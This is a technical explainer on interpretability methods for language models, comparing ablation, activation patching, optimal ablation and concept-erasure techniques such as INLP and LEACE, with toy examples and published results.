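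They give two reasons for not sampling every activation separately. First, the result would depend on how the researcher draws the graph. An attention layer can appear as a single node or as one node per head, and separate sampling would treat the two drawings differently even though the model is the same. Second, they want each component's inputs to remain somewhat reasonable, with some of the correlations found in training, though they aren't sure which correlations matter. They expect that if every node had its own donor, they would immediately have to add claims about which nodes belong together.

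This second reason weakens the original case for resampling. It implies that a component's values may need to fit with those of other components, and replacing only one component's values with those from a random input doesn't ensure that fit either.

Chan and colleagues combined activations from up to 51 donor inputs in a single run when they tested their most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, compared with 88% and 84% for two less detailed versions. They concluded that it was subtly wrong, perhaps because it missed some pathways or misidentified some features. But a hypothesis that got every feature right and only left out which values go together could also lose performance, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. One of the method's developers later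 wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what such percentages meant.

A shared donor has a different weakness. If everything that feeds the output comes from the same donor, the run reproduces the donor's output. That is why the error in the table falls to zero, as it would for any model whose output is constant, whatever its components do. When a researcher tests a circuit, a single donor makes the activations outside the circuit consistent with one another, but the circuit still receives signals about a different prompt. Geng and colleagues found cases under resampling, zero ablation and mean ablation in which this kind of test scored the worse of two circuits higher.

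Generating activations that resemble real ones doesn't solve the problem either. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares copying the activations of all the selected attention heads from one donor with sampling them from a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance. It cautions that matching these statistics doesn't guarantee a natural state.

In the a-times-b example, both components have mean 0 and variance 1 and are perfectly correlated, so the matching Gaussian gives both the same random number g. The output is then g², which averages the correct value of 1 but varies widely around it. Its mean squared error is 2, the same as when a came from a random donor. The error arises because the Gaussian preserves the correlation but doesn't restrict each value to +1 or −1.

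### When errors cancel

Contradictory activations usually make a component look more important than it is. Resampling can also make a wrong hypothesis look right if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings are known and finds two examples of this.

In the simpler example, the inputs are pairs of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The "model" always returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can replace the first bit with a random one, which makes the model's answer random. A random answer is also wrong half the time, so the average loss stays at 0.5 and the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

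This model was no better than random to begin with, but the same thing can happen with a better one. In the other example, the correct answer is the sum of a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1. The model adds up the list correctly and then adds 2, so it is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. Resampling that entry has three possible effects:

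| Change to the last entry | Share of runs | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average is still 2, so the hypothesis again recovers 100% of the loss. Random labels would have given an average error of 6.

This cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, since swaps can't improve on perfect answers. It is also easy to detect by looking at individual examples. In the second case, the loss changes by 2 on half of the runs, so the average change is 1. A commenter on the post suggested averaging the size of these changes instead of comparing the two averages, and another suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the intact model's. Li and Janson's measure already compares outputs this way, and it can't be negative on any input, so improvements on some inputs can't offset damage on others.

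People disagree about whether causal scrubbing should do this too. A reply to the second suggestion argued that part of a model's behaviour is noise, for example interference between features that share the same neurons. An explanation of why the model performs well on average shouldn't have to reproduce that noise, but a direct comparison of outputs would penalise it for failing to. The original commenter answered that anything that changes the outputs is part of how the model works, and might matter a lot on other inputs. The direct comparison seems right for a claim that a component can be removed without changing the behaviour, but less clearly right for a claim about average performance.

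Using separate donors can also produce a false positive, as Chan and colleagues point out. Suppose two components always add identical harmful noise, each with variance 1, so their sum has variance 4. If the two activations come from separate donors, the noise is no longer correlated and the variance of the sum falls to 2. The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than it should, so a hypothesis that overlooks the correlation looks more accurate than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most, which would expose the omitted correlation.

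### Adding noise instead

Gaussian noising, an older method, corrupts a prompt without using a donor. It adds random numbers to the embeddings of the most important tokens, such as the name of a landmark. The researcher then restores clean activations one component at a time to see which components bring back the right answer. Meng and colleagues popularised the method in 2022 in their work on where language models store facts.

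The results depend heavily on how much noise the researcher adds. Chan and colleagues note that noise of a fixed size may have no effect on an activation that is much larger. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. They write that by 2024 researchers were no longer using the method much.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) provides the main evidence against noise. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacing the key tokens by similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum", using 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. When they restored groups of neighbouring MLP blocks, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. With token replacement, the peak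 was hardly visible. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

This shows that the choice of corruption method can change the conclusion, but it doesn't show which conclusion is right. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak is an illusion, and token replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

Their experiments on the IOI circuit are more informative because earlier work had already described what the heads do. They corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on average. When token replacement made the other name the repeated one, the heads switched to the new correct name and otherwise behaved as usual. Under noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

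Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' normal mechanism. The even split alone is weak evidence for that, since removing the information about the repeated name would probably have the same effect. Judged by its effect on attention, token replacement is the method that adds false information, since it makes the heads attend strongly to the wrong name for the original prompt.

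Other results do suggest disruption. Restoring the clean activations of the S-Inhibition Heads, which largely determine where the Name Mover Heads attend, should bring back the right answer under either corruption. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, Zhang and Nanda got 1.04 after token replacement and only 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one early head appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. That head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

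Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested only models with up to 6 billion parameters. They recommend replacing tokens and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

### How much does a matched prompt help?

Activations from a counterfactual donor conflict with the other components' activations in fewer ways than activations from a random donor do. This is probably the strongest practical reason to prefer a counterfactual donor.

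As with the IOI corruptions, swapping activations between similar prompts misses components that track what the prompts share. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that detects a political leader or determines that the answer should be a country.

The choice of which word to corrupt can hide important components. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main Name Mover Heads. When they corrupted the first mention of each name, they found all three in almost every version of the experiment.

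Even when the prompts are matched, the inserted activation also conflicts with the rest of the model on the feature under study. An activation from a Biden prompt, inserted into a Merkel prompt, still pushes the answer towards "America", while any component that the researcher didn't replace still carries information about Merkel. In the a-times-b example, there is no matched donor to use, because no input differs in a and agrees in b.

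Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when looking for relevant components and broad changes when testing a finished circuit. In this test, the donors should vary every feature that the circuit supposedly uses, so a closely matched donor is no longer an option. The test also involves the most replacements, so the components left running receive the most contradictory signals.

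## How much of a measured effect comes from misinformation rather than loss?

Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete everything a component's activation held about the current input, so deletion can't explain why they can give very different estimates of how much the component matters. Li and Janson built optimal ablation on this observation. They look for the replacement value that does the least damage and attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing.

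### The least harmful constant

The method formalises Li and Janson's question about the best the model could have done on the task without the component. Only the component's value may change, and the rest of the model stays as trained. "Without" means that the ablation must be total. "Best" means that if two total ablations do different amounts of damage, the smaller amount counts, since the more harmful ablation removes nothing extra.

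Let g(c) be the average loss, usually a KL divergence, with the component fixed at c on every input:

g(c) = E[loss between M(X; c) and M(X)]

Optimal ablation uses the constant c* that minimizes g, and g(c*) is the optimal gap. No formula gives c* for a real network, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start from the component's average over the task's prompts and repeatedly adjust the constant to lower the ablated model's loss on small batches, keeping the model's weights fixed. For an attention head, they tune the constant before the head's last linear map, so that it affects only the parts of the residual stream that the head can write to.

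The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Suppose another method replaces the activation with A′, which may be random. Because the ablation is total, A′ is independent of the input, so learning that A′ equals some value a says nothing about which input the model is processing. The average loss in that case is just g(a). The method's overall gap is the average of these losses, and none of them is below g(c*):

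gap of the other method = E[g(A′)] ≥ g(c*)

For zero and mean ablation, A′ is a single value. For resampling, the gap is an average over donors, including the especially harmful ones. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose donor depends on the current prompt.

Any other total ablation therefore has a gap equal to the optimal gap plus some excess. Both replacements contain no information about the input, and the other components are the same, so Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. Gradient descent may stop short of the true minimum, which would make the measured optimal gap too large and the excess too small, so the method is more likely to understate spoofing than to exaggerate it.

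### How large is the excess?

Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on IOI prompts. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is a component's average over prompts with the names replaced by random distinct names.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
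| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the effect of zero ablation, 82% of the effect of resampling and 67% of the effect of mean ablation.

The average optimal gap is only about 9% of the average mean-ablation gap, compared with 33% for the median component. Components with large gaps dominate an average, so this difference suggests that the components that looked most important under mean ablation tended to have the most inflated scores.

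Counterfactual ablation is close to the optimum for the median component, but its average gap is more than eight times larger. It also leaves in place whatever the two prompts share, so it can't delete more than total ablation. In their conference talk slides, Li and Janson cite this combination of less deletion and more damage as evidence that spoofing causes most of the loss.

They also point out that optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907. They regard counterfactual ablation as probably the best earlier estimate of deletion, because its matched prompts avoid many contradictions. The similarity is only modest support, because counterfactual ablation has spoofing of its own. Mean ablation and resampling also reach about 0.83, so spoofing distorts a rough ranking of components much less than it distorts estimates of how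 much each component matters.

### Why the mean falls short

An appendix to Li and Janson's paper presents optimal ablation as a generalisation of mean ablation. The mean is the best single guess at a component's value when error is measured as squared distance from the true value. Optimal ablation instead measures error by the guess's effect on the model's output. The two methods can give different values even when the later computation is linear, if its coefficients vary together with the component's value.

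Suppose the component is a single number A and the later layers multiply it by M(X), which depends on the rest of the input. The average squared error, E[M(X)²(c − A)²], is smallest at

c* = E[M(X)² A] / E[M(X)²]

This is still an average, but it gives more weight to inputs on which the later layers are more sensitive to A. If A is 10 on half of the inputs, where M is 1, and 0 on the other half, where M is 0, then the ordinary mean is 5, and replacing A with it gives an error of 12.5. Replacing A with 10 gives no error, because the later layers are not sensitive to A when its true value is 0.

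### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson also searched for circuits on IOI and on a task called Greater-Than, in which the model continues prompts like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Their search gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. Each run keeps some edges, ablates others, and gives the rest a random mixture of the original activation and the replacement. The gradients for these mixtures show whether more of the original signal would help, and the search uses them to adjust the probabilities, with a penalty for larger circuits.

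For optimal ablation, the search tunes the constants at the same time. Each component sends the same constant along all its ablated edges at every token position after the opening padding token. Before scoring a finished circuit, Li and Janson discard these constants and tune new ones over 10,000 batches.

With 1,000 of the 32,491 edges kept on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The gap with resampling is partly due to the prompts. IOI uses several sentence templates, so a prompt about Alice and Bob finding a bone might receive activations from one about a long argument, with different words at nearly every position. Greater-Than has a single template, and resampling did much less damage there.

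The choice of ablation also changed how good the hand-built circuits looked. Under the other methods, the search found IOI circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. For Greater-Than, the corresponding reductions were 70–84% and 42%. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuits probably contain the important components, since researchers based them on a detailed study of the model, and that spoofing made them look worse than they were.

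That is plausible, but another explanation also fits. If tuned constants can make up for part of what a circuit lacks, they will narrow the difference between a mediocre circuit and the best one.

Optimal ablation also showed clearer differences between layers than the noise used in earlier factual recall experiments. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced the subject of each prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower", with a tuned constant, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. Restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group recovered more than 20.2% under noise. For groups centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

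The higher peak is partly a result of Li and Janson tuning the constant to make the restored run as accurate as possible. The low figures for the middle layers are more informative, since the same tuning didn't make those layers look important.

### What the minimum still contains

Optimal ablation works on one of the two toy examples from the earlier sections but not the other. It works when the model outputs a² and a is +1 or −1. Optimal ablation then sets a to one of those values, which correctly shows that the task needs no information from a.

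However, gradient descent would never find that constant if it started from the true mean, c = 0, because the error at a constant c is (c² − 1)², which has zero slope there. In practice, the average over a finite sample would usually be slightly off zero, which is enough to send the constant towards +1 or −1.

When the model outputs a × b and a always equals b, replacing a with the best constant, 0, still leaves an error of 1. The task can be done without any information from a, so this optimal gap is entirely spoofing.

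Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the gap is meant to measure. If the rest of the model must stay fixed, an error of 1 is the best it can do without a, but 1 is too high as a measure of lost information. In general, the optimal gap is an upper bound on deletion, and the amount by which another total ablation's gap exceeds the optimal gap is a lower bound on that method's spoofing.

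Li and Janson acknowledge that when a component normally conveys strong and exact information, it may have no value that expresses uncertainty about the input. Suppose a later layer checks only whether a component is positive or negative, and outputs one of two equally common labels with certainty. Replacing the component with any constant makes the layer output the same label every time. That label is wrong for half of the inputs, so the KL divergence is infinite, whereas losing the information alone would give a divergence of only log 2.

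### Could the constant be doing the task?

Tuning the constants raises the opposite concern, that they might improve the circuit rather than just replace what is missing. Under this method, GPT-2 small's heads and MLP blocks have about 18,000 adjustable numbers in total, and gradient descent sets them all to bring the output closer to the intact model's. A constant can't indicate which name is right on a particular prompt, but it could raise the scores of names in general or strengthen a component inside the circuit.

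Li and Janson tested this by tuning constants for random circuits. If the constants could produce the behaviour on their own, random circuits should do nearly as well as those found by the search. The table gives the losses on IOI for circuits of 400–500 edges.

| Ablation outside the circuit | Random circuits | Circuit from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| Resample | 6.53 | 1.78 |
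| Counterfactual | 4.26 | 0.19 |
| Optimal | 2.72 | 0.18 |

The tuned constants reduce the loss of random circuits by 40% compared with mean ablation. But these circuits still perform far worse than the circuit found by the search, so the constants aren't performing the task by themselves. Li and Janson tuned the constants for only 200 batches in this test, although a smaller check suggested that more training wouldn't help the random circuits much.

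Random circuits are a fairly easy test, though. A search tries many combinations of edges and can keep one that happens to work well with its constants, even if the intact model doesn't use those edges together. Drori used a nonsense task to check whether a search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do, and that task would be a harder test for optimal ablation.

More recent evidence comes from the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, argue that a circuit should reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. When GPT-2 small had to choose between the two names in an IOI prompt, it chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They measured how often the hand-built 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model:

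| Replacement outside the circuit | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activations from a three-name prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Zhang and colleagues tuned the optimal constants to match the model's own output distribution rather than the correct answers, yet the circuit gave the correct name on 90% of the prompts that the model got wrong. The same tendency appears across the eight circuits they tested, four of them on a task about Python documentation. Optimal constants gave the highest agreement with the model's correct answers for all eight circuits, but with its errors for only one.

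We would expect this from constants that favour the usual behaviour. Errors made up only about 1% of the IOI prompts used for tuning, so reproducing them hardly affects the average loss. The three-name prompts reproduced more of the errors, but this isn't clearly an advantage, because they also made the circuit wrong on nearly 9% of the prompts that the model got right. Guessing randomly between the two names would also reproduce half of the errors.

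The constants explain only part of the effect, because the ablated heads also held real information about these prompts. Under mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads at particular token positions and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The circuit's agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A fixed bias towards the wrong name, tuned to lose the same number of correct answers, achieved only 20.4% agreement on errors.

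Some of the missing information was about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the restored heads read from a word like "bone" with what they would read from "snack", the circuit went back to giving the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A component with a small optimal gap may therefore still have an effect specific to the input, but one that matters on too few prompts to change the average much.

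### Needed, or merely used?

Replacing a component's output with a constant can also hide the component's role by activating a substitute. Redwood Research gives the example of a module, M2, with a backup that takes over when M2's output is zero. Zero would be a very good constant in this case, so M2 would seem to barely matter under optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation correctly answers Li and Janson's question here, because the model can do well without M2, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the model normally performs the task. Li and Janson accept that tuned constants may bring in mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for a task. They think a model is unlikely to have many of these for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. But the backup heads on IOI, their main test case, are an example of this redundancy.

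### Use in later work

Optimal ablation is more practical than counterfactual ablation in that it needs no matched prompts. Li and Janson compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so most activations would come from the wrong token. Optimal ablation avoids this by using a single constant for all positions, and could in principle work on ordinary text.

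The main disadvantage of optimal ablation is that tuning the constants is slow. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes it as too slow for larger models when the search tunes the constants and the circuit together. The benchmark instead tunes the constants once in advance, to predict the task's correct answers, and uses them in a method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. It scores the resulting circuits by distance from the full model's behaviour, where lower is better. For GPT-2 on IOI, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.03 for counterfactual activations.

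The comparison favours counterfactual activations, because the benchmark also used them to evaluate the circuits. A fairer test used a model with a known circuit and scored how well each method identified the true edges. Means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual activations 0.73. Constants tuned in this way, which takes less computation than the full method, therefore showed no advantage over means, but we can't infer from this how the full method would have done.

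Recent papers don't always use optimal ablation, even when they mention it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it among the alternatives to zero ablation and calls zero an arbitrary value, but its main experiments use zero ablation and its robustness check uses mean ablation.

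## What does projecting out a direction remove, and what can it write in?

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation replace a component's whole activation, even if the researcher only cares about one concept it represents. Projection ablation removes only a single direction, which ideally carries a single concept, and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. But the coordinate along the removed direction still has to take some value, and later components still receive it as input.

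### One coordinate in a rotated frame

Let A be a component's activation on the current input and v a vector of length 1. The dot product v · A measures how far A extends along v, and projection ablation subtracts exactly that much:

A − (v · A) v

If the activation is A = (7, 1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), then v · A = 5, and projecting out v gives (7, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). In axes rotated so that the first one points along v, this changes the first coordinate from 5 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so projection ablation is zero ablation of one coordinate. In the original axes both coordinates change, and a later component that reads only the second one receives −3 instead of 1.

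Projection therefore inherits the main weakness of zero ablation, because it deletes the coordinate's constant offset along with its variation. Restoring the mean activation μ keeps the offset:

A − (v · (A − μ)) v

Adding the mean back after projecting out a direction sets the coordinate along that direction to its average on every input. A researcher could instead copy the coordinate from a donor input, which is patching within a subspace. The offset can matter a lot in practice. *Centered Ablation* (2026) describes how projecting out a direction at a model's last layer can make its output collapse, and cites earlier work in which re-anchoring a projection at a mean reportedly prevented collapse.

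Many experiments still use the version without the mean. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction found at layer 40 of a language model and projects it out at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back. In two runs of 50 completions each, the behaviour under study survived in only 9 completions of the first run and 5 of the second. When a random direction was projected out as a control, the behaviour persisted, but the wording changed in 42 completions of the first run and 44 of the second. So removing even an arbitrary direction at every layer visibly affects the output.

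### Finding the direction

Early work on removing gender from word vectors chose directions by hand, for example the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
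2. Project out the direction (or directions) that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network trained on the same edited vectors still got 85.0% right. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP only guards against linear classifiers.

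The number of rounds is a problem for ablation, because every extra direction may carry something unrelated to the concept. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced INLP's 10 to 15 rounds on this task with a single projection. Their mean projection removes the direction

w = μ₊ − μ₋

rescaled to length 1, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two classes. They also explained why INLP needs so many rounds. It typically uses a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes and so depends mostly on the points at the edge of each. The bulk of the points may still be separated after the projection.

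INLP's extra rounds brought the word vectors closer to a standard benchmark of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489, against 0.373 after mean projection). Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by following mean projection with random projections. The later rounds of INLP apparently acted as random ablations, and the improvement had little to do with gender.

### Why one direction is enough

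The theory behind this result comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It proves that linear predictors cannot read a concept from a set of activations if and only if the activations have the same mean in every class. "Cannot read" means that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (one where the loss of an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the losses).

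The first half of the proof is short. Take any linear predictor b + WA and consider the inputs of class z. Because the loss L is convex, its average over these inputs is at least the loss at their average activation:

E[L(b + WA, z) | z] ≥ L(b + W E[A | z], z)

If every class has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of predicting b + Wμ for every input, so the linear predictor can't beat the best constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a predictor can start from the best constant guess and lower the standard cross-entropy loss by tilting its output slightly along the difference between the means.

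The theorem also explains why INLP is inefficient. Let d be the difference between the two class means. After projecting out a unit direction w, the difference becomes d − (w · d)w, which is zero only if w points along d. The direction found by a support vector machine usually doesn't, so part of the difference remains for the next round. Mean projection removes d itself, so it finishes in one step.

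### LEACE

Equal class means can be achieved in many ways. Belrose and colleagues look for the edit that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that apply a matrix and add a constant. The solution is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

r(A) = A − W⁺ P W (A − μ)

From right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, then applies a whitening matrix W, which rescales the activations so they have the same variance in every direction. P keeps only the directions that covary with the concept in this rescaled space. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activation. The mean of the activations does not change.

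For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to something easier to interpret. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

r(A) = A − s(A) d, with s(A) = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (A − μ) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Mean projection, with the mean restored, has the same form but uses s(A) = d · (A − μ) / (d · d). Both methods move the activation along the direction between the class means, and they differ only in how far they move it. Mean projection sets the activation's coordinate along d to the average, whatever caused it to deviate. LEACE moves the activation in proportion to the best linear estimate of the concept, so variation along d from other causes can remain.

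### A worked example

Suppose a concept z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a component's activation has two coordinates, x₁ = z + x₂ and x₂, where x₂ is noise with variance 1 that is independent of z. A later part of the network recovers z by computing x₁ − x₂. Belrose and colleagues use a similar example to compare two ways of erasing a concept.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d lies along the first coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero and gives (0, x₂). For LEACE, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

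Σ = [2 1; 1 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

with semicolons separating the rows. Taking d = (1, 0), we get s(A) = x₁ − x₂ = z. LEACE subtracts exactly z from the first coordinate and gives (x₂, x₂).

| Edit | Activation | What the later part reads as z | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z + x₂, x₂) | z | 0 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, x₂) | −x₂ | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

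Orthogonal projection and LEACE both remove all trace of z. But after orthogonal projection, the later part receives −x₂, the noise with its sign reversed, in place of the concept. Because −x₂ is independent of z and has the same variance, this is similar to replacing the concept with its value from a randomly chosen input. LEACE in effect replaces the concept with its average, so its error is half as large.

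The difference is clearest if x₂ is also always +1 or −1. The natural activations are then (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). Orthogonal projection turns them into (0, 1) or (0, −1), which the intact model also produces often, so a check for unusual activations would find nothing wrong. Yet the later part still reads a definite value for the concept, and that value is wrong on half of the inputs. LEACE gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which never occur naturally, but the later part then reads 0 instead of a false value. LEACE's effect is milder if the later part responds in proportion to its reading. If the later part only checks whether the reading is positive, 0 may still push it to one answer.

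INLP shows how choosing the wrong direction can lead to the loss of other information. The support vector machine separates these four points perfectly with the direction (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second equals z. Projecting it out gives (x₂ + z/2, x₂ + z/2), from which a linear classifier can still predict the concept better than chance. The second round then removes the only direction left, which erases x₂ along with the concept.

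The theorem puts almost no constraint on the replacement. Any edit that gives (a x₂, x₂) equalises the class means, and the later part then reads (a − 1)x₂. With a = 5, the edit would hide the concept from linear predictors as well as LEACE does, but the later part would read 4x₂. Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to keep the edit small. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses it to preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen task variable. Neither criterion considers how the result will affect the next layer.

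LEACE also fills in the first coordinate using a correlation learned from the fitting data. If x₁ and x₂ are related differently on other inputs, the value it writes there will be wrong.

### Erasing at every layer

After a researcher erases a concept at one layer, a network can often recompute it from the surrounding text. Belrose and colleagues therefore erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models from 2023, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in layer order because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection and doesn't restore the mean. For a concept with two classes, SAL removes the same direction as mean projection.

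The table gives the loss for four of the seven models, in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, not its context.

| Model | Intact | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
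| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, but that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. They attribute the overestimate to SAL also damaging other features.

The last column suggests that SAL's edits misled later layers as well as removing information. A predictor with no information about the context could still guess by token frequency. SAL was supposed to remove only part of speech, but it left all seven models with a higher loss than that baseline, which lost information alone can't explain. LEACE also exceeded the baseline in three of the four Pythia models, so a minimal edit at each layer doesn't prevent the problem when the edits accumulate. SAL differs from LEACE in both the missing mean and the orthogonal projection, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SAL's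 extra damage came from each.

LEACE's projection is oblique, so unlike an orthogonal projection, it can lengthen a vector. In these experiments, this made activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models, until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The mixture still equalises the class means.

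### Amnesic probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model then predicts words. They explicitly assume that the change in behaviour after neutralising some information measures how useful that information was.

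The assumption fails if the edit also removes something else or inserts something false, so the method includes two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, which should hurt performance less than removing the targeted ones. The other adds the correct (gold) labels for the erased property back to the edited activations. If losing the property caused the drop in performance, performance should recover.

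Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on BERT, a 2018 language model, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They erased three properties: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of its sentence (41 classes), its fine-grained part of speech (45 classes) and its coarse part of speech (12 classes). The intact model predicted the right word 94.12% of the time when that word was visible in the input.

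| | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed by INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Directions removed by mean projection or LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |
| Accuracy after INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Same number of random directions | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Accuracy after mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Same number of random directions | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
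| Accuracy after LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Same number of random directions | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing those INLP chose. By the method's own standard, INLP therefore gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE passed this random-direction control for all three. The same pattern appeared when BERT had to predict hidden words instead.

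The result for fine part of speech also reversed an earlier finding. Elazar and colleagues had measured 12.31% accuracy after targeted removal and 56.47% after random removal, which looked like clear evidence that BERT uses this information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attributed the reversal to chance factors in INLP, such as the classifiers' starting weights, which affect how many rounds it needs and therefore how many directions it removes.

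However, the random control removed more than INLP did, even though both used 779 directions. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions almost certainly cover the whole space, and removing them leaves essentially nothing. INLP's directions overlapped, and removing them lowered the number of independent dimensions in the test data from 739 to 110. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.31 between the original and edited activations after INLP and −0.04 after the random removal. INLP's failure here is therefore a sign that it removed far too much for any comparison to be informative, not evidence that its directions mattered less than random ones.

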